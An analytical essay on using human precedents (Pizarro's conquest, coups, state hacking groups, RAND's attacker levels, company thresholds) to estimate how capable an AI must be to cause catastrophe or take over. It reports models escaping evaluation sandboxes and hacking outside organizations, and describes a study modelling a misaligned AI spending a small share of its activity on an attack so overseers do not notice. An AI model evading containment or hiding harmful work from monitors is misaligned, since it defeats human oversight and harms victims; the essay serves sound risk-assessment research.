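# Human individuals and organizations as benchmarks for how capable a dangerous AI must be

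## What a human precedent can say about a dangerous AI

Many researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use human examples to estimate how capable a system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. State hackers have switched off power grids, a few hundred soldiers have brought down an empire, and small groups of officers have seized governments overnight. Each case gives some idea of the skill, numbers and resources required. A *human precedent* is a person or organization whose recorded success or failure researchers use to judge what an AI would need.

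The Spanish conquest of Peru is a favourite example. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 soldiers, ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa and took him hostage. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed this alongside two other Iberian conquests of the period in a 2020 piece for the research group AI Impacts. He concluded that a small AI taking over the world in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think. The conquerors held a tiny share of the world's resources, and in his view their technology and cunning were only somewhat better than their opponents'. An AI might therefore not need swarms of self-replicating nanobots or the power to persuade anyone of anything, but it would need to be about as cunning relative to its opponents as Pizarro was relative to his.

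Kokotajlo writes that his case studies prove nothing about AI, even if they are suggestive. Still, if people of ordinary human ability did something, then superhuman ability is not necessary for doing it, at least for someone in their position. Pizarro's position included armed men and horses, and Kokotajlo notes that Pizarro's claim to represent a large state may have been crucial to getting an audience at all. A single success also leaves open how often such attempts work.

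### Misalignment, takeover and capability

A *misaligned* AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and it need not be malicious to do so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

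*Takeover* means that an AI, or a group of people using AI, gains control of a state or of the world against the will of its people. Some writers, such as Bales in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, use the word only for AI systems that seize power themselves. Bales also distinguishes several forms of disempowerment. AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people (domination). People might lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for instance the ability to get food and shelter (incapacitation). Or humanity might lose its influence over where civilization goes (disenfranchisement). Bales finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI to be extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting AI to become that powerful is speculative.

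How capable an AI must be for "takeover" depends on which kind of loss is meant, and a precedent for one kind may not apply to another. For example, a junta that rules by decree is a fair model of domination, but no human conspiracy has ever disenfranchised humanity, because the conspirators were themselves human.

A *capability requirement* is the least ability an AI would need to have a real chance of carrying out a particular harmful scenario. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a developer or government says stronger precautions are due. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers and governments choose thresholds as a matter of policy,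 but a requirement is a fact about the world even if nobody knows it. A cautious developer would set the threshold below the requirement because precautions take time to build, so it would be a mistake to read a company's threshold as its estimate of the ability needed to cause a catastrophe.

The abilities an AI would need to undermine human control also depend on where people deploy it and on the safeguards around it, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out. Better oversight raises the minimum ability needed. Part of that improvement could come from AI, since some advances help people supervise other AI systems.

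The last basic term is *instance*, one running copy of an AI model. The same model can run as thousands of instances at once, so it is hard to say whether its human counterpart is a person or an organization. Bales remarks in a footnote that it is unclear how to count AI systems. The count does not matter for his purposes, but it matters a lot when comparing an AI with a force of 168.

### The AI as helper and the AI as actor

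People use human benchmarks both for an AI that helps a human attacker and for an AI that is itself the attacker, and they often shift from one use to the other.

When an AI helps a human attacker, the relevant measure is *uplift*, which is how much more the attacker can do with the AI than without it. The attacker supplies the intention, physical labour, money and laboratory, so a model could give a great deal of uplift and still be unable to carry out any attack alone. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The human benchmark in such a test is the novice, and the testers want to know how far the AI moves the novice towards an expert's results.

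An AI that acts by itself has to supply everything the human precedent supplied, or get people to supply it, and one missing step can stop the whole operation. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes two catastrophes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability or better, could cause. In an *AGI takeover catastrophe*, a misaligned system disempowers humanity. In an *AGI misuse catastrophe*, people use a system that faithfully serves them to subjugate everyone else. The paper presents these as a dilemma, because making AGI serve human goals removes its reason to take over but gives would-be tyrants a tool. The distinction matters when choosing a benchmark because a general with an obedient AI already has an army, while an AI acting against everyone, including the general, would have to find one.

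Events in July 2026 show that motive is a poor guide to which of these two cases applies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models got around controls isolating them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organizations. None of the victims had noticed. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), the models were working on a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the AI has to find secret information in another network. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the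 testing firm had left them connected to the internet.

Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, while OpenAI called its models' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. But in both companies' incidents, the models carried out the intrusions themselves, and no human attacker picked the targets. For judging ability, these are therefore cases of the AI as actor, and should be compared to a team of human intruders rather than a novice with a clever assistant.

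Bengio and colleagues describe *loss of control* as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this requires a system with sufficient capabilities and a propensity to use them harmfully, and that people must deploy it where it has or can gain the access and opportunity to do so. Human precedents bear mainly on capability. Pizarro's motives are no guide to a model's, and a precedent is misleading about opportunity unless someone checks what access the humans had. Opportunity mattered in Anthropic's incidents, because the company had eased its usual safeguards for the tests and a route to the internet was open by mistake. The incidents are evidence of what the models could do under those conditions, and weaker evidence of what they could do with the usual safeguards in place and no route to the internet.

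### Why people serve as the yardstick

No AI has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind at issue, so there are no past cases to count. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such history, and AI may fail in new ways.

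Abstract scales of ability fill some of the gap, but they do not measure outcomes. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that researchers have proposed as relevant to loss of control, including deception, persuasion, autonomous replication and situational awareness (a system's ability to use information about itself and its surroundings, such as the fact that it is being tested). Experts disagree about which combination would be enough for loss of control, and at what level. A high score on a persuasion test does not establish whether the system could persuade a garrison to change sides. Some garrisons in history have changed sides, and there is some record of who persuaded them and what it took.

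Developers and governments can also set thresholds by using training compute as a rough proxy for danger, estimating the probability and size of the harm directly, or writing threat scenarios and testing whether a model would make one of them feasible. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute an imperfect proxy and direct risk estimates too hard to produce reliably at present, which helps to explain why capability thresholds have become the most common kind in companies' safety frameworks. The people who set capability thresholds usually draw on human precedents to decide which capabilities to include and at what level.

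Some historical comparisons are not meant to establish how capable a dangerous AI must be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 Chilean coup. Six months before the coup, President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 percent, yet he could do little to prevent the military from defecting. The paper uses this example to illustrate how an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful opponent with other objectives. It acknowledges that humans conducted the whole coup, but suggests that a sufficiently autonomous AI could one day orchestrate something similar through remote coordination. The comparison illustrates speed and surprise well enough, but it is weak evidence about capability, because Chile's officers already commanded the troops, and the hard part for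 an AI would be getting any troops to obey it.

### One system, several reference classes

Choosing a precedent means choosing a *reference class*, the group of past cases with which someone compares a new case to judge what it can do or how likely it is. But any case belongs to many such groups. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek describes the *reference class problem*, which is that we can classify an event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

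Let X be the event that a certain AI seizes power, and suppose that the AI fits two descriptions, A and B. Past cases of A give one estimate, P(X | A), and past cases of B give another, P(X | B), and the two generally differ. One could resolve the difference by estimating P(X | A and B), but each added description leaves fewer past cases to estimate from, and no past case matches a description that fits the AI exactly.

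One imaginary example is a system of ten thousand instances of the same model, running on rented servers. The instances are expert programmers, earn money by selling their services online, and have no robots.

If an analyst classes the system as a hacking team, it is an enormous one. The record of such teams suggests that it could get into well-defended networks and stay there for months, but that it would not take over a country, since no hacking team ever has. Another analyst might class it as a company. A staff of ten thousand is large but unremarkable, and courts and tax offices deal with firms of that size every day. Companies hardly ever conquer anything, and the famous exception, the East India Company, had an army. A third analyst might class it as a state. States have seized power far more often than hacking teams or companies, having conquered their neighbours throughout history.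 But the system would be a state with no territory and a population of ten thousand, about the same as Tuvalu's.

The system is the same in each of these analyses, but the estimated danger differs, and so does what the system is said to lack. Classed as a hacking team, it lacks political reach; as a company, armed force; and as a state, land and recognition. Two people can agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about how capable it must be to be dangerous, because they started from different classes.

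Hájek argues that all the main accounts of probability face a version of this difficulty, not only the one that defines probability as the frequency of past events. This includes the subjectivist account, on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who gives a takeover a 5 percent chance "on judgement" still faces the difficulty, because the judgement depends on what sort of thing the forecaster took the AI to be.

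*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small when predictions cover many individuals at once. These tools cannot resolve the problem for an individual case, such as an AI's first attempt at takeover. Comparisons with common events such as network intrusions or frauds are probably more reliable, because there are more such events. For rare events, an analyst can try several reference classes and check whether the conclusion stays the same. Or the analyst can give up on a probability and ask which steps the humans took and whether an AI could take them. That question is more tractable, but the analyst still has to decide which humans to study.

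### Two directions of error

A precedent can make the capability requirement look higher than it is. This happens when the humans took a hard route where an easier one was open, or worked under limits that an AI does not share, such as needing sleep and years of training and being impossible to copy. A developer who watches for a single AI as good as the best human hacker may overlook the danger from thousands of instances of a mediocre model, and wrongly feel safe. Kokotajlo's complaint about "god-like" technology concerns this kind of error. He thinks better software for military drones, cyberwarfare, intelligence analysis and propaganda might be enough, without any new physical technology.

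A precedent can also make the required capability look lower than it is. Human actors have *standing assets*, things they possess before they begin and cannot get by thinking harder, such as a body, a legal name, an office or allies. If an analyst credits the success to skill alone, an AI with the same skill will seem more dangerous than it is. The famous cases are also mostly successes, and others may have tried the same thing with equal ability and failed. Defences change too, so a feat that worked against earlier safeguards may require more capability now. This error is less dramatic but still harmful, because it leads people to restrict harmless systems and direct scarce attention to the wrong ones.

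The same comparison can contain both errors. An AI could run far more than 168 instances, which suggests that the group could succeed even if each instance were less able than one of Pizarro's soldiers. But each of those soldiers had a body and a weapon, which suggests that an AI without either would have to be more able in other ways. Nobody knows the size of either correction, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Anyone who draws a capability requirement from a human precedent should therefore say whether the requirement is more likely to be too high or too low, and why.

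## Turning a human operation into a capability requirement

To turn a human precedent into a capability requirement, an analyst chooses a feat, records what the people who did it had to work with, works out which of those things an AI could supply, and states the resulting requirement. Suppose, for example, that ten criminal hackers spend four months breaking into an AI developer's network and steal the *weights* of its best model, the learned numbers needed to run it.

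### From the feat to the requirement

A capability requirement should describe the operation in a way that an AI could in principle match, including the kind of target, its defences and what counts as success. "Stole a file" is too loose, because a careless start-up and an intelligence agency are very different targets. "Stole this file from this company in March" is too specific, because it describes a single event that can't be repeated. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research organization RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues asked experts how feasible various attacks would be for different attackers. They told the experts to assume an average technology company with only widely available security. An attack counted as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if getting them out took further attacks. Reading the resulting scores as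 the chance of a complete theft would therefore underestimate the ability needed for one.

The analyst then records what the hackers had, starting with their labour and skill. The *workload* of an operation is the hours of skilled human labour it took or would take. At 2,000 hours per working year, ten people put in about 6,700 hours over four months. The analyst records calendar time separately, because the hackers may have spent part of those months waiting for an employee to open an email, and extra hackers would not have shortened the wait.

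The money needed for an attack is hard to record, because the cost of one operation may be a small part of what a newcomer would have to spend. Nevo and colleagues give the example of an estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code remotely through the Chrome browser. A state that already maintains such tools pays much less for each further attack.

The hackers' standing assets might include servers they set up years ago and a home country that does not extradite them. The record should also cover the victim's weaknesses. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how attackers might steal AI research ideas, reports that experts considered some methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and tricking staff. These methods work mainly because of lapses on the defender's side. Luck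 is the hardest factor to detect afterwards, because the log of a successful break-in looks the same whether the hackers had a 90 percent or a 5 percent chance of success.

Once the record is complete, the analyst asks whether an AI could supply each entry, could replace it with something else, or would have to do without it. An AI might supply the programming and use a synthetic voice in place of the hacker who phones the help desk. It would lack the hackers' home country, which they valued as a refuge from arrest. An AI can't be arrested, but it would need protection against people switching off its servers, which may be easier or harder to get. It therefore helps to record what each asset was for.

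The resulting requirement might be that an AI with $1 million, rented servers and no prior access can do the equivalent of 6,700 hours of experienced intruders' work in four months, against a developer with ordinary security. These conditions are part of the requirement because the 6,700-hour figure no longer applies if the AI has no money or the developer has better security.

### What one success or failure can establish

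A success is evidence that everything the actor had was together enough against that opponent, but not that the actor needed each part. The hackers may have bribed an employee whose password they never used, or four of them may have done all the useful work. So 6,700 hours is an upper bound on the labour required for an actor with the same skill, money, assets and target, and the true minimum could be far lower.

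The theft is evidence that the hackers' combination of labour, skill, time, money and standing assets gives a real chance of success against this kind of target, though it is weak evidence if the hackers were lucky. If extra resources never hurt, any combination with at least as much of everything would also give a real chance. The theft isn't evidence about whether any other combination would.

An AI nearly always has more of some resources than the human group it is compared with and less of others. For example, it might have a hundred times the hackers' labour but no bank account. To compare the two, the analyst needs to know how much extra labour makes up for having no account, and a single case cannot show that. Two obscure cases that differ in one respect can be more useful here than one famous case. If another gang managed a similar theft without any accounts of its own, the lack of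 accounts is probably less of an obstacle.

There may also be several ways to succeed, each with its own minimum amount of labour. The theft might take 500 hours with an insider's help and 6,000 without it, so the labour required depends on whether the AI has an insider.

A failure shows only that one attempt fell short. An actor with an even chance of success on each attempt will fail three independent attempts in a row one time in eight. A long run of failures by well-equipped actors is much stronger evidence that they lacked something necessary, though it may not be clear what.

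Interpreting a success also requires knowing how many attempts were made. Nevo and colleagues' scores are for a single operation, and they note that at least one success becomes more likely when there are many operations. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 operations a year of a size that occupies 100 people for a year. If each of 100 operations had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Someone who studied only the successful operation might conclude that a team like that is enough, even though such a team would fail 98 percent of the time. A requirement should therefore include the number of attempts the AI could make before anyone stopped it.

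### RAND's scale of attackers

The invented gang is based on the middle of a real scale. Nevo and colleagues define five *operational capacity levels*, OC1 to OC5, which rank hacking operations by the resources behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026. The last column below, which is not RAND's, multiplies the number of people by the number of years by 2,000 hours per year.

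| Level and RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | About 40 hours |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | About 160 hours |
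| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced information security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure but no access; or an insider with access and far fewer resources | About 6,700 hours (for the ten professionals) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | 200,000 hours |
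| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people in similar fields, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades; the same state resources | 4 million hours |

RAND gives only loose durations, so the labour figures depend on how one reads them. The figures here take "several days" as five working days, "several weeks" as four weeks, "several months" as four months and "years" as two years. Reading "several months" as six would raise OC3 to 10,000 hours, and reading "years" as five would raise OC5 to 10 million. The figures also describe the top of each level, because a level covers all operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the team in its definition. RAND offers the levels' titles only as examples of who might belong there.

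The budgets suggest how much the hours leave out. An OC4 operation has up to $10 million for 100 people, or $100,000 each. If that has to cover a year's pay, little is left for equipment, and the operation depends on infrastructure that the state has already paid for. Legal cover lets the staff work from an office without fear of the police. A state that intercepts communications may be able to read a target's messages in transit, which even skilled analysts cannot do without access to the traffic. An OC5 team may start with access that its predecessors obtained twenty years earlier.

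Nevo and colleagues list 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including hacking, bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. They judge eight of them likely infeasible at OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible at OC4 or OC5. So 200,000 hours of labour would not be enough to make a gang or an AI an OC4 attacker. Together, 600 OC3 gangs could supply as many hours as an OC5 operation, but not its expertise. Labour is the easiest part of OC5 for an AI to match, because thousands of fast instances could get through 4 million hours of work quickly.

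OC3 also includes a lone insider, such as a senior researcher, who has much less expertise and money than the ten professionals but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment. This gives a rough estimate of how much labour access can replace. A model that writes code inside its developer's network has some of the insider's access from the start, so comparing it with ten outsiders would probably set the capability requirement too high.

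RAND's feasibility scores also depend on whether the attacker would be willing to attempt the attack, given the costs and risks. Fear of prison may stop a criminal from attempting an attack he could carry out. A low score for a human attacker therefore does not always mean that the attack is difficult, and an AI might be more or less cautious than a human.

RAND designed the scale to help AI developers protect their weights, mostly from human thieves, and each level has a matching security level. Using it to judge an AI attacker goes beyond that purpose. The scale defines each level as having all the capacities of the levels below, so labour, money and standing assets rise together. This is roughly true of gangs and states, but an AI could do as much work as an OC5 group on an OC1 budget. Classing such a system as OC5 would exaggerate what it could do, but that would be a smaller mistake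 than classing it as OC1.

### Human actors in company thresholds

AI developers also describe many of their capability thresholds in terms of people, partly because uplift depends on who receives it. A state with a chemical weapons programme gains nothing new from a model that explains how to make a known agent, but a small cell of amateurs might. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers a catastrophic outcome only if, without general-purpose AI, it could not happen at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or at the same cost. OpenAI uses nearly the same test.

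The least capable actor in these documents is someone with a little training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) sets a threshold for AI that can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. To meet its threshold, a model must give novices meaningful help in creating known threats beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Meta refers to small cells of low- or moderate-skill actors. The actors are similar, but Anthropic's threshold includes deploying the weapon while OpenAI's covers only creating it, so a model helping the same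 novice could meet one threshold but not the other.

Thresholds for novel weapons involve more capable actors. Anthropic's threshold concerns a well-resourced team that could use a model in place of one of the world's leading specialists at every stage from designing an agent to spreading it. According to its footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, there might be hundreds of such specialists in the world, and the harm would be at least comparable to that of COVID-19. OpenAI's equivalent involves an expert who develops a highly dangerous novel threat with the model's help. Meta's involves a group with extensive resources that the model helps to develop a novel biological agent meaningfully faster.

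Anthropic has changed the human actor in its threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for AI that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". By early 2026 the actor was a moderately resourced team with expert backing, and in May 2026 Anthropic adopted the wording about replacing a leading specialist. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record based on one of Anthropic's system cards, reports that the company regards the May change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. ("CB-2" is Anthropic's label for this threshold.) The new wording is still more useful for deriving a requirement, because it specifies the one scarce kind of expertise that the model has to supply to a team that already has money and trained staff.

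Meta defines one of its hacking scenarios by the amount of work human experts would need to do. In it, an AI finds and exploits flaws in widely used software that would take a team of experts at least a month, on average, to discover, and it does so much faster or more cheaply than anyone could without such AI. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework's middle tier is for models that give substantial uplift to small organizations.

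Other thresholds concern AI that does the work alone. OpenAI's Critical level for biology includes a model that, once connected to suitable equipment, can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". For cybersecurity, it covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carrying out new kinds of attack given only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

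OpenAI explains the Astra decision by saying that the model, with the right tools and access, can do this work across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A person may therefore still choose the target and provide the access. The threshold covers AI that needs no help with the work itself, whether it pursues its own goals or a person's.

The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* come closer to that case. A model in the middle tier has an impact broadly equivalent to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. A model in the top tier surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects, works autonomously for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion of human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as largely exploratory.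 Both tiers compare the model with individual experts, whereas RAND's most capable attacker is an organization of 1,000 people. A model that outperforms every individual could still fall well short of that organization, unless many instances can work together as well as its staff do.

Anthropic compares AI with an organization in its threshold for automated research. Models meet the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic notes that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The same caution applies to calculations of the labour involved in hacking or weapons work.

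Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI doesn't use a human comparison. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Sabotage by such systems could plausibly and irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. A moderate capacity is enough because the systems already have this access, so their nearest human equivalent is RAND's insider.

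Meta mostly avoids using human actors as benchmarks for loss of control too. Its scenarios include an AI that disables its monitors and one that changes its behaviour to evade them. Meta reasons that many routes to catastrophe involve the failure of the same few controls, and that the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee. This approach seems better than using a human precedent when the developer built the monitor and can test a model against it directly. It helps less with opponents that nobody can test against, such as a foreign army.

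### What a named actor leaves open

A named actor gives people outside the field a better sense of scale than a benchmark score, because most of them have some idea of what a science graduate can do and few know what 70 percent on a virology test means. Graduates are also a practical comparison because a developer can recruit them, give half of them the model and measure the difference, which is not possible with a state weapons programme.

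The names become less precise as the actors become more powerful. "Moderately resourced state programs" could describe dozens of countries with very different laboratories. Anthropic's footnote about PhDs and millions of dollars is more specific but omits the size of the team. Meta's month of work by an expert team also omits it. A month is about 170 working hours per person, so a team of three would work about 500 hours and a team of thirty about 5,000. Nevo and colleagues found that even their experts agreed much less about feasibility for OC4 and OC5, the levels that matter most for an AI capable of catastrophe, than for OC1 to OC3.

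The human benchmark also changes over time, because experts now use AI themselves. If a model has to match an expert who can use last year's model, the threshold rises with every release. Companies avoid this by fixing a date. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, and the help it gives OpenAI's own researchers with their 2024 baseline. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. RAND's levels have no such date, though an operation that took ten professionals several months in 2024 may take fewer people today.

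The opponent gets even less attention than the actor. OpenAI's "reasonably hardened targets" and Meta's environments with security "typical for that class" could each cover defences that take widely different levels of ability to defeat.

None of these thresholds includes a probability of success. They refer to "significant" help or "meaningful" assistance, so readers have to guess whether the team would then succeed one time in two or one time in fifty. Two people could agree on the team, its budget and its target, and still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, because they assume different probabilities of success.

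## State hacking units

Hacking appears in many accounts of how an AI might take over. An AI could steal money to pay for servers and human helpers, break into government records to destabilize an election, or switch off a power grid. None of this requires a body, and much of it is programming, which current models do very well, so skilled hackers look like a closer match for an AI than Pizarro's soldiers do.

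Most of the largest known hacking operations are the work of *advanced persistent threats* (APTs), skilled and usually state-backed groups that stay inside their targets' networks for months or years. In takeover scenarios, an AI tends to get similar results in a single line, such as "The AI hacks the government", with no detail on how many people the human hackers needed or how long they took. Victims, security firms and prosecutors have published a good deal about the attacks, so some of those details are available, but the size of the attacking team is nearly always a guess.

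### What the hackers achieved

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo describes an espionage operation that began in 2019. Cozy Bear, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, used the American software company SolarWinds to reach that company's customers. The hackers gained hidden access to 18,000 organizations and chose more than 200 to spy on, including Microsoft, the US Treasury, the Pentagon and NATO. They went undetected for about 14 months. Technology executives told a US Senate hearing that at least a thousand engineers had worked on the attack, though some of their companies were victims and had a reason to make the attackers look formidable. The group copied a great deal of information, but nothing in the public record suggests that it could give orders to any of the agencies it had entered.

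Stuxnet, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, was the first known cyberattack to cause physical damage. It destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and became public in 2010, after spreading well beyond the plant. It took about five years to develop. The security firm Symantec estimated that the code needed five to ten core developers for about six months, plus testers and managers. That would be 5,000 to 10,000 hours for the developers, not counting the intelligence work needed to learn how the plant operated. Some estimates say Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years, but some analysts think the delay was much shorter.

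Russian hackers caused blackouts in Ukraine in December 2015 and again in December 2016. *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), by the security scholar Lennart Maschmeyer, reconstructs both attacks from forensic reports and interviews in Ukraine. By his account, the hackers spent 19 months on the 2015 attack, about five to reach the control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate the equipment. They cut power to 230,000 people, but the power companies' staff restored it within six hours by switching to manual control. The hackers were also lucky, because the companies had found the intrusion months earlier and done nothing.

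The 2016 attack took 31 months, including the work on the earlier attack, and could in theory have done lasting damage to the machinery. But the hackers made a basic technical error, and staff restored power in 75 minutes. Nobody has published the size of the team. The US Justice Department later charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over the group's destructive malware, but six is at best a minimum for the team's size.

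North Korean hackers mostly steal money. The FBI blamed North Korea for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the largest theft of its kind up to then. Safe, the company whose wallet software Bybit used, traced the theft to a developer's computer that the hackers had compromised 17 days before. The number of people involved is unknown, and the 17 days don't include the years North Korea spent building up its hacking units. Bybit borrowed to cover the loss and stayed in business. Cryptocurrency transfers are public, so investigators could follow much of the money, and the thieves still had to launder it.

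State hackers did better at spying and theft than at sabotage. Nobody can undo the theft of a secret or reverse most cryptocurrency transfers, but engineers can restore power. This suggests that hacking would be more useful to an AI for gathering money and information than for disabling a country, unless the damage were much harder to repair than it was in Ukraine.

### Why such operations are slow

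In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argued that cyberattacks bring only a marginal advantage, which goes to the stronger side. Many commentators had taken Stuxnet as proof that such attacks would let weak actors hurt strong ones cheaply and anonymously. Lindsay pointed out that turning a software flaw into a working weapon was very complex, and concluded that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assume. He also found cyber operations most attractive when deterrence is working and states want to hurt each other without starting a war.

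Maschmeyer's explanation is that hackers face a trade-off between three things they want:

- *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect.
- *Intensity* combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- *Control* is the hackers' command over the systems they have entered and over the effects they cause there.

Hackers work in secret and through other people's machines, and both take effort. When they gain speed, intensity or control, they therefore tend to lose some of the other two.

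He tested this on five major operations against Ukraine from 2014 to 2017. The clearest example is NotPetya, malware that the group behind the blackouts released in 2017 after only six months' work. It disabled an estimated 500,000 computers in Ukraine and cost the country about 0.5 percent of its GDP that year. But the hackers could not control its spread, and it reached 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state oil company Rosneft. It also led to American sanctions. The group then spent twelve months on a more controllable successor, which affected about 200 targets, mostly in Russia. Maschmeyer judges that NotPetya was the only one of the five that measurably affected the balance of power, and even that did not change Ukraine's course towards the European Union.

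Healey (2022) objected in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that this assessment ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off and becomes less effective as its goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, such operations would be less effective for an AI attempting a takeover, since few goals are more important or, for an AI that might be shut down at any time, more urgent.

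Five operations by one country against another are a small sample, though. The second blackout was shorter partly because the Ukrainians had learned from the first, so a trade-off within the attack doesn't fully explain the difference. The hackers were slow because they spent 14 months learning to operate unfamiliar equipment, and an AI that reads manuals quickly might need far less time. In the SolarWinds operation, according to Nevo, a person controlled every intrusion by hand, which gave the group good control but may have limited the number of victims it could handle. An attacker with an instance of a model for each victim could closely control thousands of intrusions at once. AI could therefore ease the part of the trade-off that comes from a shortage of skilled labour, but it would help less against an engineer who can switch a substation to manual control.

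### From hours of work to days on the calendar

A 2023 study used APTs as the reference class for cyberattacks by advanced AI and tried to estimate how long such an attack would take. It began with the workload of the SolarWinds operation. The study discounted the executives' figure of a thousand engineers to 200, and assumed that each had worked the equivalent of eight full weeks:

200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

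It also estimated that an APT might need at least 10,000 hours of skilled work just to assemble the servers that hide its communications, and used 10,000 hours as the minimum for an attack on a high-value target. These numbers are rough, because the eight weeks are an assumption and the server estimate rests on the author's intuition. If a thousand engineers had worked full time for all 14 months, the workload would have been about 2.4 million hours.

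The study then converts the workload W into calendar time T:

T = W / (N × V × F)

N is the number of instances, V is how many times faster than a human each one works, and F is the share of their activity that goes into the attack. The study includes F because it assumes a misaligned AI that is supposed to be doing other work. If ten instances assigned to language research all began writing malware, someone would notice, so the AI does its assigned work most of the time and attacks the rest of the time. According to the study, devoting even 10 percent of activity to the attack would probably be too conspicuous.

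The study gives three examples with a workload of 10,000 hours. The table below recalculates them and adds the results for 64,000 hours.

| Instances (N) | Speed (V) | Share (F) | Time for 10,000 hours of work | Time for 64,000 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 10,000 hours (417 days) | 64,000 hours (7.3 years) |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 2,000 hours (83 days) | 12,800 hours (533 days) |
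| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 hours (6 minutes) | 0.64 hours (38 minutes) |

The study gives 100 hours, or four days, for the system with ten instances, which would be correct only if the instances spent all their time on the attack (F = 1). The correct figure is more than a year, which is outside the range of 1 to 100 days that the study counts as feasible. The system with a hundred instances could complete the smaller workload within that range, but not the larger one. It would need about 91 years to do the 4 million hours of work of RAND's top level of attacker.

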